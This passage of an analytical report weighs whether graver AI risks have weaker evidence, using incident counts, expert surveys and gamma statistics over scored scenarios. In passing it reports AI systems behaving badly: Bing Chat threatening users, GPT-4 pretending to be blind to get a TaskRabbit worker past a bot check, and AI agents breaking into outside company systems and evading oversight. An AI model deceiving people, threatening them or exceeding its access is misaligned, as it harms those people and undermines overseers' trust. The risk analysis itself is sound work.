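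Those figures make large losses look rarer than they are, because an incident that has nothing to do with money can also get a 1 for financial harm. The 10 incidents rated 5 make up about 3% of the 332 that got a rating other than 1. The ratings are also rough, because a language model assigns them using a method that TIME described as not yet fully validated. It is hard to believe that ten AI incidents have each cost $100 billion, so either a 5 in the tracker is much milder than a 5 on the severity scale used here, or some of the ratings are wrong. The figures also err in the other direction, because news reports miss many minor incidents and over-represent prominent ones, as Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*.

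For the worst scenarios the count is zero, and how reassuring that is depends on how long people have been watching. Suppose that events of some kind happen independently, at a constant average rate of λ per year. The probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none is

λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T.

Transformer notes that no AI-enabled biological attack has happened since ChatGPT came out about four years ago. Four years without an attack puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at about 0.75 attacks a year. It would take 300 years without an attack to bring the bound down to one a century.

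Engineers and doctors use the same reasoning. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability* applies the formula to machines that have not yet failed. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that a complication unseen in n operations could still have a probability of 3/n, if n is more than 30. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before it broke apart in 1986. Nine straight successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per launch.

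The large number of chatbot conversations gives a tight bound on the risk per conversation, but it doesn't tighten the bound on attacks per year. If people have had a billion conversations in four years and none has led to an attack, the bound is three attacks per billion conversations. At the same rate of use, that is three attacks every four years, the same bound as from simply counting four years without an attack.

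The bound is not an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using an upper bound to be conservative can backfire in later calculations. A government that took 0.75 as the yearly rate of pandemics killing a million people would expect 750,000 deaths a year, and could justify almost any measure to prevent them. The bound is also the same for every event that hasn't happened in four years, however far-fetched, so it can't help rank risks.

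Winkler and colleagues recommend starting from whatever else is known. Suppose the history of terrorism supports an estimate of 2% a year and carries as much weight as one event in 50 years of observation. Four more years without an event would lower the estimate only slightly, to one in 54, or about 1.9%.

Rarity explains why a harm is missing from the record, but the steps towards it, such as break-ins and successful laboratory tests, needn't be rare too. If rarity were the whole explanation, all the extreme scenarios would be at evidence level 3, like a regional blackout, a permanent loss of control and an election decided by AI-made falsehoods. But the engineered pandemic is at level 2 and the permanent loss of human influence is at level 1, so something else must also be lowering their scores.

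### Timing

A constant rate is a doubtful assumption for a technology that changes every few months. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, finds signs that incidents are becoming less frequent per unit of use while the largest losses per incident are growing. A prominent case in 2022 involved an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2026 there was a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits. If an event's rate had doubled every year, four years without the event would be compatible with a current rate of about 2.2 a year, three times the bound for a constant rate.

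Some harms may also need capabilities that no system has yet. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal argues that a trend line through deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current AI, not the future systems people worry about. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models systems close to a threshold, where a small fluctuation can cause a sudden jump and extreme damage. If loss of control works like this, a good record so far is little more reassuring than El Louadi's sixty years without an intelligence explosion.

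If timing explains the weaker evidence, evidence should appear as capabilities develop, starting with the early steps. Misalignment fits this pattern very well. In 2023, Hadshar found no public example of a misaligned system seeking power. Laboratory results followed in 2025, and agents broke into real companies in 2026, once they were good enough at hacking. The AI Incident Database (2026), which collects news reports of AI failures and misuse, also describes a pronounced cluster of incidents involving agents early that year, though some of it may be due to more people using agents.

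The case of biological weapons is less clear. Models beat virologists on written tests before anyone had shown that they help novices much in a laboratory. We would expect this whether practical help comes later or never comes.

A lack of capability doesn't explain why AI political persuasion hasn't had large effects on elections. AI is already more persuasive than champion debaters, so if capability had been the obstacle, those effects should have started to show by now.

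Timing as an explanation can excuse a lack of evidence indefinitely. People who give this explanation can avoid the problem by naming the capability in advance and saying what should follow once it exists. For example, someone might claim that novices will benefit from AI in the laboratory once models stop recommending the wrong materials. The next laboratory trial could then show that the claim is wrong.

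### Which worries survive study

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in ten for misaligned AI and one in 1,000 for climate change. He also says that the case for AI risk is the most speculative of those for the major risks in the book. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel shows how more speculative risks could get higher estimates even if nobody reasons badly.

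Someone who hears a plausible argument that humanity is in danger might reasonably think there is a 10% chance that the risk is major. If research settles the question, there is a 90% chance that the answer will be reassuring. In the 1960s and 1970s, for example, many serious people feared a catastrophe from overpopulation, which in hindsight was not a major risk. Because research tends to dispel the worries that are easy to study, those that remain tend to be hard to study.

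Suppose that there are ten such risks, each with a 10% chance of being real, and that research settles five of them. On average, it confirms 0.5 risks and dismisses 4.5. That leaves an average of 5.5 risks to worry about, of which five (91%) are unsettled. There is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that research confirms none of the five it settles, leaving only unsettled risks to worry about.

Each unsettled risk still has a 10% chance of being real, so the five together include an average of 0.5 real dangers, the same as the five that research settled. A sceptic who looked only at the unsettled risks might wrongly conclude that they are exaggerated, because nearly all of them rest on weak evidence.

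Expecting further study to be reassuring is no reason to worry less now. If study has a 90% chance of lowering the estimated probability of a disaster to zero and a 10% chance of raising it to certainty, today's estimate should be 10%. Garfinkel accepts that people who worry about misaligned AI will probably look over-worried in hindsight, but he still thinks it is rational for them to worry more about it than about risks they understand better.

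The starting figure matters a lot. One reader replied that 10% is too high because closer study would lower the probability of about 99 in 100 such worries to 1%. Even if the remaining one became a certainty, the starting figure could be no more than about 2% (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1). The list of worries would look much the same, but the expected number of real dangers among its five unsettled risks would be 0.1 instead of 0.5. Garfinkel answered that he means only the most plausible worries, and that something like the collapse of honeybee populations should start below 1%.

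Another reader thought 50% might be a reasonable starting probability for AI, because building something more powerful than humans is dangerous in itself. If so, studying the worries would confirm them as often as it dispelled them, and a third of those left on the list would be confirmed dangers. People who think the existing arguments are strong therefore have little need for Garfinkel's explanation.

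All ten risks in the example are equally severe, so the argument links weak evidence to worry but not to severity. It explains why graver risks would have weaker evidence only if people rank risks by how much they worry about them, which mixes severity with likelihood, or if graver harms are harder to study. They often are. For example, the law restricts realistic experiments on weapons, and nobody can run a trial in which a society permanently loses its influence.

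The cases give mixed support to the prediction that study usually reduces worry. Novices with AI looked less dangerous after the laboratory trial than they had after the written tests, and AI persuasion has looked less powerful in elections so far than it did in the experiments. But Anthropic became more worried about its four incidents after it re-ran the models. Research hasn't settled any of the extreme scenarios, so the cases can't show how often worries about them turn out to be right.

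### Who produces the evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that what is known about AI risks depends heavily on who does the research and who has something to lose from it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. Academics are not fully independent either. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that a large majority of computer science faculty have worked for large technology companies or received money from them.

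These pressures could weaken the evidence for both mild and grave harms, but they probably affect the graver ones more because AI companies hold more of the information about them. A fraud victim can complain to the FBI without an AI company's help. But when someone asks a chatbot for help with a virus, or an agent leaves its test environment, most of the record is on the developer's computers. If this explanation is right, evidence about grave risks should grow when companies look for it and publish what they find. That happened in 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

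Slow, structural harms are also easy to miss because they usually have no specific date. Only 24 of the 1,498 incidents that Giudici and colleagues analysed fall under socioeconomic and environmental harms, but such harms would look rare in a database of news stories even if they were common.

Better reporting rules could fill some of these gaps. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions, and it has records of the miles driven, so Abraham and colleagues could compare incidents with the amount of driving. For most other uses of AI, nobody knows how many incidents go unreported or how much the AI is used. Casper and colleagues want governments to require incident reports, registration of the most advanced models and protection for whistleblowers. Such rules would produce information without restricting what a model may do, so in their view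 a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt them sooner. The information could lead to stricter regulation, as developers may fear, but only if it persuaded policymakers that stricter regulation was needed.

Safety researchers have incentives too, and theirs favour alarming results. Summerfield and colleagues observe that most people who study AI scheming are sincerely worried about it, which makes it easy for them to read too much into a model's behaviour. A small, close-knit group writes most of the papers, and the press reports them prominently. In one popular story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test designed to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and used the site for GPT-4, which couldn't browse the web.

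Less grave risks are exaggerated too. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post in which the AI Incident Database called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian called the post a study in a headline.

Selective reporting can make a harmless model look dangerous. Suppose a researcher tries 20 scenarios and publishes only the most alarming result. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of looking dangerous in each scenario, the researcher will have something alarming to publish 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Readers who don't know about the other 19 scenarios will overrate the result.

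The two biases affect different kinds of evidence, so they don't cancel out. Companies that avoid disclosure withhold cases from real use, which would be at level 3 or 4, while researchers who look for alarming behaviour add laboratory results at level 2. A grave risk would then have many dramatic experiments and few real cases. Misalignment looked much like that until the summer of 2026. The evidence that changed this is harder to attribute to alarmism than the earlier experiments were, because it came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had good commercial reasons to keep quiet.

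### What counts as evidence

Some people count only harm that has already happened as evidence of risk. Casper and colleagues quote a 2024 open letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed a Californian AI safety bill. The members objected that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating harmful weapons. By this standard, there can be no conclusive evidence for a catastrophe until it happens.

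This explanation predicts that no extreme scenario will reach evidence level 4 before it happens, and none has. But that would be true whether the risks were real or imaginary, so it doesn't help us tell which they are. The explanation also can't account for differences lower on the scale, such as why a regional blackout is at level 3 and a permanent loss of human influence is at level 1.

Scientists in other fields sometimes predict harm before anyone has detected it. Early research on the ozone layer predicted what would damage it and where to look for the damage, which led people to check. By a similar standard, a theory of loss of control in AI would deserve credit if it predicted what agents would do in a situation nobody had yet tested, but not if it was compatible with every possible result.

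### When missing evidence is a reason for doubt

Missing evidence counts against a risk only if the evidence would probably have appeared by now had the risk been real. The answer differs between the extreme scenarios:

| Extreme scenario | Main reasons for the missing evidence | Is it a reason for doubt? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made falsehoods decide a national election | The effects seem to be small | Yes, about large effects |
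| An engineered pandemic | Rarity and limits on research | Hardly, though the laboratory trial is a reason to doubt large benefits for novices from the models of mid-2025 |
| Weeks without power across a region | Rarity | Hardly |
| Permanent loss of control | Timing | Not yet, but increasingly as agents become more capable |
| Permanent loss of human influence | Timing and difficulty of study | Not yet |

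A good explanation for missing evidence removes a reason to think a risk less likely, but it doesn't make the risk more likely. If someone gave the permanent loss of human influence a 1% chance and then learned why evidence about it is hard to get, they should still give it a 1% chance. To persuade them that it is more likely, believers in the risk need a supporting argument or observation, and so far they have offered mostly arguments.

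## How grouping, scoring and dates change the result

Someone else could score the same scenarios differently, group them differently or choose another date, and might then reach a different answer about whether graver risks have weaker evidence. The survey of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues is the largest outside ranking to compare with. It shows which risks experts consider grave and how much the choice of categories matters, but it didn't cover the strength of the evidence.

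### What the experts expected

Saeri and colleagues ran their survey in three rounds between September and November 2025. It covered 24 risks, and experts estimated the harm from those they knew well over the five years to late 2030, assuming that nobody added safeguards specific to AI. These five risks had the highest expected severity:

| Risk | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
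|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Catastrophe" includes losses above $100 billion as well as mass death. MIT FutureTech, the research group that publishes the survey's data, explains that experts had to use the highest severity level if several types of harm were possible. Some of the 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks may therefore come from very expensive cyberattacks that kill nobody.

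False information ranks among the five most severe risks and has plenty of evidence, but the evidence and the severity belong to different scenarios. The survey defines the risk as AI systems inadvertently spreading falsehoods, which chatbots already do all the time, and the first *International AI Safety Report* counted reliability problems among the well-established harms. The documented errors are mostly small, whereas the catastrophic outcomes in the rubric include a global breakdown of truth and trust. The high ranking of this well-documented risk therefore may not count against the inverse relation.

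False information's rank also depends more on the middle of the scale than on the top. It has a 12.8% chance of level 5 and an average of 3.44, so its other outcomes must average (3.44 − 5 × 0.128)/0.872, or about 3.2. The same calculation for dangerous capabilities gives about 3.1. Experts thought false information was less likely than dangerous capabilities to cause a catastrophe, but expected slightly worse harm from it if no catastrophe occurred.

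No single evidence level fits the weapons and cyberattacks category, because it includes malicious software, autonomous weapons and biological weapons. On the scale used here, an engineered pandemic is at level 2 and ordinary data theft is at level 4. The category also overlaps with dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues concede that an AI system helping to make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both, so the same imagined pandemic may have raised both of the survey's highest figures.

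The ranking also depends on the question asked. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth by expected severity, but eighth when all the experts each chose the three risks that worried them most.

### Why expected severity is a poor test

Because expected severity includes likelihood, which people judge partly from the evidence, new evidence can change it even when the harm stays the same.

Suppose experts give a 2% chance to a disaster that would kill over a million people, scored 5 for severity, and a 98% chance to negligible harm, scored 1. The expected severity is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 = 1.08. If a convincing laboratory test then leads them to raise the chance of disaster to 20%, the expected severity rises to 1.8, even though the disaster itself would be no worse. If this happened with many risks, those with better evidence would look more severe, and the claim that graver risks have weaker evidence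 would seem false.

The bias could also go the other way. Experts who know little about a risk may, as a precaution, spread their probability over all five levels, including the worst. Weak evidence would then make a risk look more severe. The survey can't show which effect is larger, so a correlation in either direction would be a poor guide to severity itself.

Saeri and colleagues also list reasons to treat the probabilities with caution. Their experts specialise in AI risks and have no proven record as forecasters. People who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their colleagues, and each expert rated only risks within their own field, where their concern may be greatest. Of the 826 experts invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey. Small changes in the wording of the severity levels could also move a risk across the survey's 10% comparison line.

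### The case against risk probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more fundamental objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They accept that people may publish such forecasts, but argue that governments shouldn't base policy on them, because a government that uses a probability to justify restricting people's freedom has to be able to explain where the number came from.

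Insurers can explain their risk estimates because they have records of crashes involving similar drivers, but no comparable record exists for human extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor consider proposed substitutes, such as the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution, and conclude that none of them helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

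A good theory can sometimes make up for missing records. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can estimate the frequency of large ones. They can also calculate roughly how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. For AI, the unknowns are technological progress and how governments will respond, and no comparable theory connects small incidents with large ones. Researchers therefore can't use the break-ins of 2026 to estimate how likely loss of control is.

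Without records or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a months-long tournament that began in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Participants had incentives to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

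One might hope to settle the matter by trusting whoever has the best record. Narayanan and Kapoor show why this fails for rare events. Imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability, and another who knows them too but never reports a figure below 1%. The second would badly exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk. But if the events they forecast have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one forecast in a hundred would differ at all, and then only slightly. With a floor of ε, the number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart is roughly

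1/ε⁴ with the logarithmic score, and 1/ε⁶ with the Brier score,

which are two standard ways of grading forecasts. For ε = 0.01, that is a hundred million or a trillion forecasts. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report a figure that is too high.

A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable principle for choosing policies, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

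Their argument is strongest for extinction, and weaker for the survey by Saeri and colleagues, which covers milder catastrophes and only five years. Some of its forecasts can be checked in 2030. The experts gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other six more than 5%, so on average they expected catastrophes from at least 18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1 of the 24 risks. They didn't necessarily think that even one was likely, because a 10% chance of 21 catastrophes at once would give the same average, and a single disaster might count under several headings. Still, five years without a catastrophe would be some evidence that the experts were too pessimistic.

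A comparison testing whether graver AI risks have weaker evidence should leave out probabilities. It is easier to judge how bad a pandemic would be, and how far anyone has observed AI contributing to one, than to judge the chance of one happening by 2030.

### Ten scenarios compared

The table gives one ordinary and one extreme scenario from each of the five cases. The scores are judgements, and the case sections explain the current ones.

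| Scenario | Severity | Evidence, early 2025 | Evidence, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scam or sexual deepfake with one victim | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| An AI agent breaks into an outside system | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Fewer entry-level jobs, for each worker affected | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| A local biological attack | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Interrupted service at one hospital or utility | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| AI-made falsehoods decide a national election | 4 | 3 | 3 |
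| An engineered pandemic | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Weeks without power across a region | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Permanent loss of control | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Permanent loss of human influence | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Severity and evidence both have ordered levels, but the distance between levels has no fixed meaning. Level 4 evidence isn't twice as strong as level 2. A suitable measure is therefore gamma, which uses only the order. It compares the scenarios two at a time:

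gamma = (C − D)/(C + D).

C is the number of pairs in which the graver scenario has the stronger evidence, and D is the number in which it has the weaker evidence. Gamma ignores pairs with equal severity or equal evidence. A value of −1 means the graver scenario has weaker evidence in every remaining pair, 0 means there is no overall tendency, and +1 means the graver scenario always has stronger evidence.

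For example, a pandemic is graver than a scam and has weaker evidence, so that pair adds one to D. A regional blackout is graver than a local biological attack and has stronger evidence, so that pair adds one to C. Ten scenarios make 45 pairs. Ten of these tie on severity and another ten tie only on evidence, which leaves 25. For late 2026, C is 3 and D is 22, so gamma is (3 − 22)/25 = −0.76.

This is a strong inverse relation, but it comes from ten hand-picked scenarios, and each appears in nine pairs. A significance test would treat the pairs as more independent than they are. It is more useful to check how much gamma changes if someone disagrees with a score. The last column below gives the lowest and highest gamma that can result from moving a single severity or evidence score up or down by one level.

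| Comparison | C | D | Gamma | Range after one change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten scenarios, late 2026 | 3 | 22 | −0.76 | −1.00 to −0.48 |
| The same, with evidence levels 3 and 4 merged | 3 | 14 | −0.65 | −1.00 to −0.26 |
| One combined score for each case | 0 | 2 | −1.00 | −1.00 to +0.50, or undefined |
| Ten scenarios, early 2025 | 4 | 15 | −0.58 | −1.00 to −0.22 |

In the main comparison, no single change makes gamma positive. Moving the evidence on entry-level jobs down to level 2 weakens the relation most. Someone who thinks the hiring figures have nothing to do with AI might make that change. Moving the local biological attack up to level 3 makes the relation perfect, because all three pairs in C involve that scenario.

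The choice of scenarios makes little difference either. The case sections also include scores for data theft from one organisation and a bank run caused by AI-made falsehoods, and they score scams and sexual deepfakes separately. Using all thirteen scenarios gives −0.79. Adding a sixth severity level for permanent loss of control or influence, which some might consider much worse than a million deaths, gives −0.71.

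Most of the relation comes from the size of the events, since 15 of the 22 pairs in D compare an ordinary scenario with an extreme one. Only seven compare two ordinary scenarios or two extreme ones, and these are better suited to testing whether graver kinds of risk have weaker evidence. All seven fit the relation, but five of them compare ordinary harms, such as a scam and a local biological attack. The four scenarios at severity level 5 have evidence levels of 1, 2, 3 and 3, so a policymaker who knows that a scenario is catastrophic can infer rather little about how good the evidence for it is.

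### Giving no extra credit for harm already done

The scale favours mild harms because no catastrophe can reach evidence level 4 before it happens. Merging levels 3 and 4 removes this advantage. A break-in that has happened then gets the same score as a loss of control that AI agents have taken a first step towards.

Gamma weakens only from −0.76 to −0.65, so the definition explains a small part of the relation. The rest depends on the three scenarios at level 1 or 2: the local biological attack, the engineered pandemic and the permanent loss of human influence. All 14 pairs in D now include at least one of them. Without the pandemic and the loss of influence, C and D are both 3, and gamma is zero.

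Using the cut-offs to sort the ten scenarios into the four combinations of severity and evidence gives a similar result. Six scenarios fit the inverse relation, because they are either mild with strong evidence or grave with weak evidence. The election, the blackout, the loss of control and the local biological attack don't fit. Half of the scenarios are grave and seven have strong evidence, so about five would fit even if severity and evidence were unrelated, barely fewer than the six that do.

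If the scoring gives no extra credit for harm that has already happened, the claim that grave AI risks have weak evidence in general gets little support. A narrower claim has more support, namely that an engineered pandemic and a gradual loss of human influence have weaker evidence than most other AI risks.

### One score for a whole pathway

People often discuss "cyber risk" or "misalignment" as if each were a single risk with one severity and one body of evidence. The natural way to score such a risk is to take the worst outcome anyone seriously discusses and the best evidence anyone has, which leads to the second and third columns here:

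| Case | Worst severity | Best evidence for any scenario | Evidence for the worst scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, sexual deepfakes and persuasion | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Biological weapons | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Attacks on infrastructure | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Misaligned behaviour | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Structural risks | 5 | 3 | 1 |

These scores pair the evidence for mild harms with the severity of extreme ones. This makes four of the five cases look like grave risks with strong evidence, which seems to undermine the inverse relation between severity and evidence. For infrastructure, the level 4 evidence is of data theft, while the level 5 severity is that of a blackout lasting weeks. The last column corrects this error. The correction matters most for structural risks, where hiring figures for young workers would otherwise count as evidence that people are permanently losing their influence over the state.

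These combined scores can't support either side. Their gamma is −1.00, but it rests on only two pairs because four of the five cases have the same severity. Scoring the pandemic as severe instead of catastrophic would change gamma to +0.50. If the worst result of AI persuasion were a worldwide breakdown of trust, which the rubric counts as catastrophic, all five cases would have equal severity and gamma would be undefined.

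The opposite mistake is to compare a typical scam with the worst scenario from each of the other four cases. That also gives a gamma of −1.00.

Published categories make both mistakes easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes scams as well as biological weapons, and malfunctions include invented facts as well as loss of control. If each group were scored by its worst severity and best evidence, all three would be catastrophic, and gamma would again have no groups of different severity to compare. Chin finds the categories in the literature on catastrophic AI risks "fairly subjective" and treats biological weapons, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control and gradual loss of control separately. Using Chin's categories would avoid some of the confusion, though each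 still contains events of very different sizes.

One common harm can dominate a category of incident records. In MIT's AI Incident Tracker, most incidents from the last three years attributed to malicious actors are frauds, scams or targeted attacks, and very few are cyberattacks. Most incidents in its system safety category involve AI that was not capable or robust enough for its task. Thousands of such reports would be good evidence about unreliable chatbots but almost no evidence about AI systems that pursue aims of their own.

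Even a narrow category can make a severe risk look better supported than it is. The first *International AI Safety Report* listed privacy violations among the well-established harms, but added that researchers had not found evidence of widespread violations associated with general-purpose AI. A breach affecting over a million people would be severe under the rubric, so rating privacy violations as both severe and well established would overstate the evidence for breaches of that size.

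### Early 2025 compared with late 2026

If graver risks have weaker evidence only because the dangerous technology is new, that relation should weaken as evidence about those risks arrives. The first *International AI Safety Report*, finished in December 2024, gives a good basis for scoring the same scenarios at an earlier date.

Scams and sexual deepfakes were already at level 4. The biological scenarios were at level 2 because in tests an AI system had sometimes produced better plans for making biological weapons than experts with internet access. Attacks on infrastructure were also at level 2 because AI systems had found and exploited some software flaws on their own and, with human help, a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. Both scenarios of misaligned behaviour were at level 2 because researchers had measured relevant abilities such as gaining unauthorised access and evading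 oversight. The election scenario was at level 3 because of the fake call from President Biden in 2024. The permanent loss of human influence was at level 1.

The evidence on jobs is harder to score. Workers were adopting AI quickly, but the payroll studies had not yet appeared, so level 2 seems right. Someone who counts rapid adoption as a step towards fewer jobs would choose level 3.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* reduced all this to two classes, with scams and sexual deepfakes in the better-supported one and hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in the other. Among the scenarios these classes cover, a scam is milder than the two biological scenarios, the two infrastructure scenarios and loss of control, and has stronger evidence than all five, so gamma is −1.00. With four evidence levels and all ten scenarios, gamma is −0.58. Part of the difference comes from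 dropping scenarios that the two classes don't cover, notably the election. The two classes also went out of date quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* said in its final version of June 2025 that evidence about weapons and loss of control had grown since its March draft.

Between early 2025 and late 2026, gamma went from −0.58 to −0.76. By this measure the relation has become stronger, even though the number of grave scenarios with strong evidence rose from one to three. If only the regional blackout and loss of control had gained evidence, C would now be 12 and D 13, and gamma would be −0.04, which is almost no relation. But three of the milder scenarios also gained evidence: the interrupted hospital or utility, the loss of entry-level jobs, and the break-in by an AI agent, which went up two levels.

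Much of this happened because one event can be evidence for two scenarios. When OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems, they completed the milder harm, a break-in, and took a first step towards the graver one, loss of control. Evidence for the break-in scenario rose to level 4, and evidence for loss of control rose to level 3. As long as evidence about a grave risk comes from smaller accidents of the same kind, the smaller accidents will usually have stronger evidence.

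Evidence about the mildest harms has also kept accumulating, although it can no longer raise their scores. The MIT AI Risk Repository shows that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of recorded AI incidents every year from 2021 to 2025.

The apparent strengthening is too small to trust. Anyone who scores the early 2025 evidence today knows what happened next, which could affect the scores. State-sponsored groups were already exploring using AI to survey their targets in early 2025. If that counts as a step towards an attack, both infrastructure scenarios were at level 3, and gamma for early 2025 becomes −0.33. If the evidence on jobs was at level 3 instead, it becomes −0.74. Neither change makes the earlier relation stronger than the current one, but lowering the current score for jobs to level 2 would weaken today's relation to −0.48. The safest reading is that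 evidence about some grave risks has improved a good deal, but the gap in evidence between grave and mild risks shows no clear sign of closing.

The gap may never close completely on a scale like this one. If someone proved that a state had used AI to develop a pandemic weapon, and researchers showed that people were losing political influence because of AI, the pandemic and the permanent loss of influence would both rise to level 3. If the other scores stayed the same, gamma would still be −0.50, because scams and break-ins would still score higher for having already happened. Merging levels 3 and 4 would change gamma to +0.25 and remove the inverse relation.
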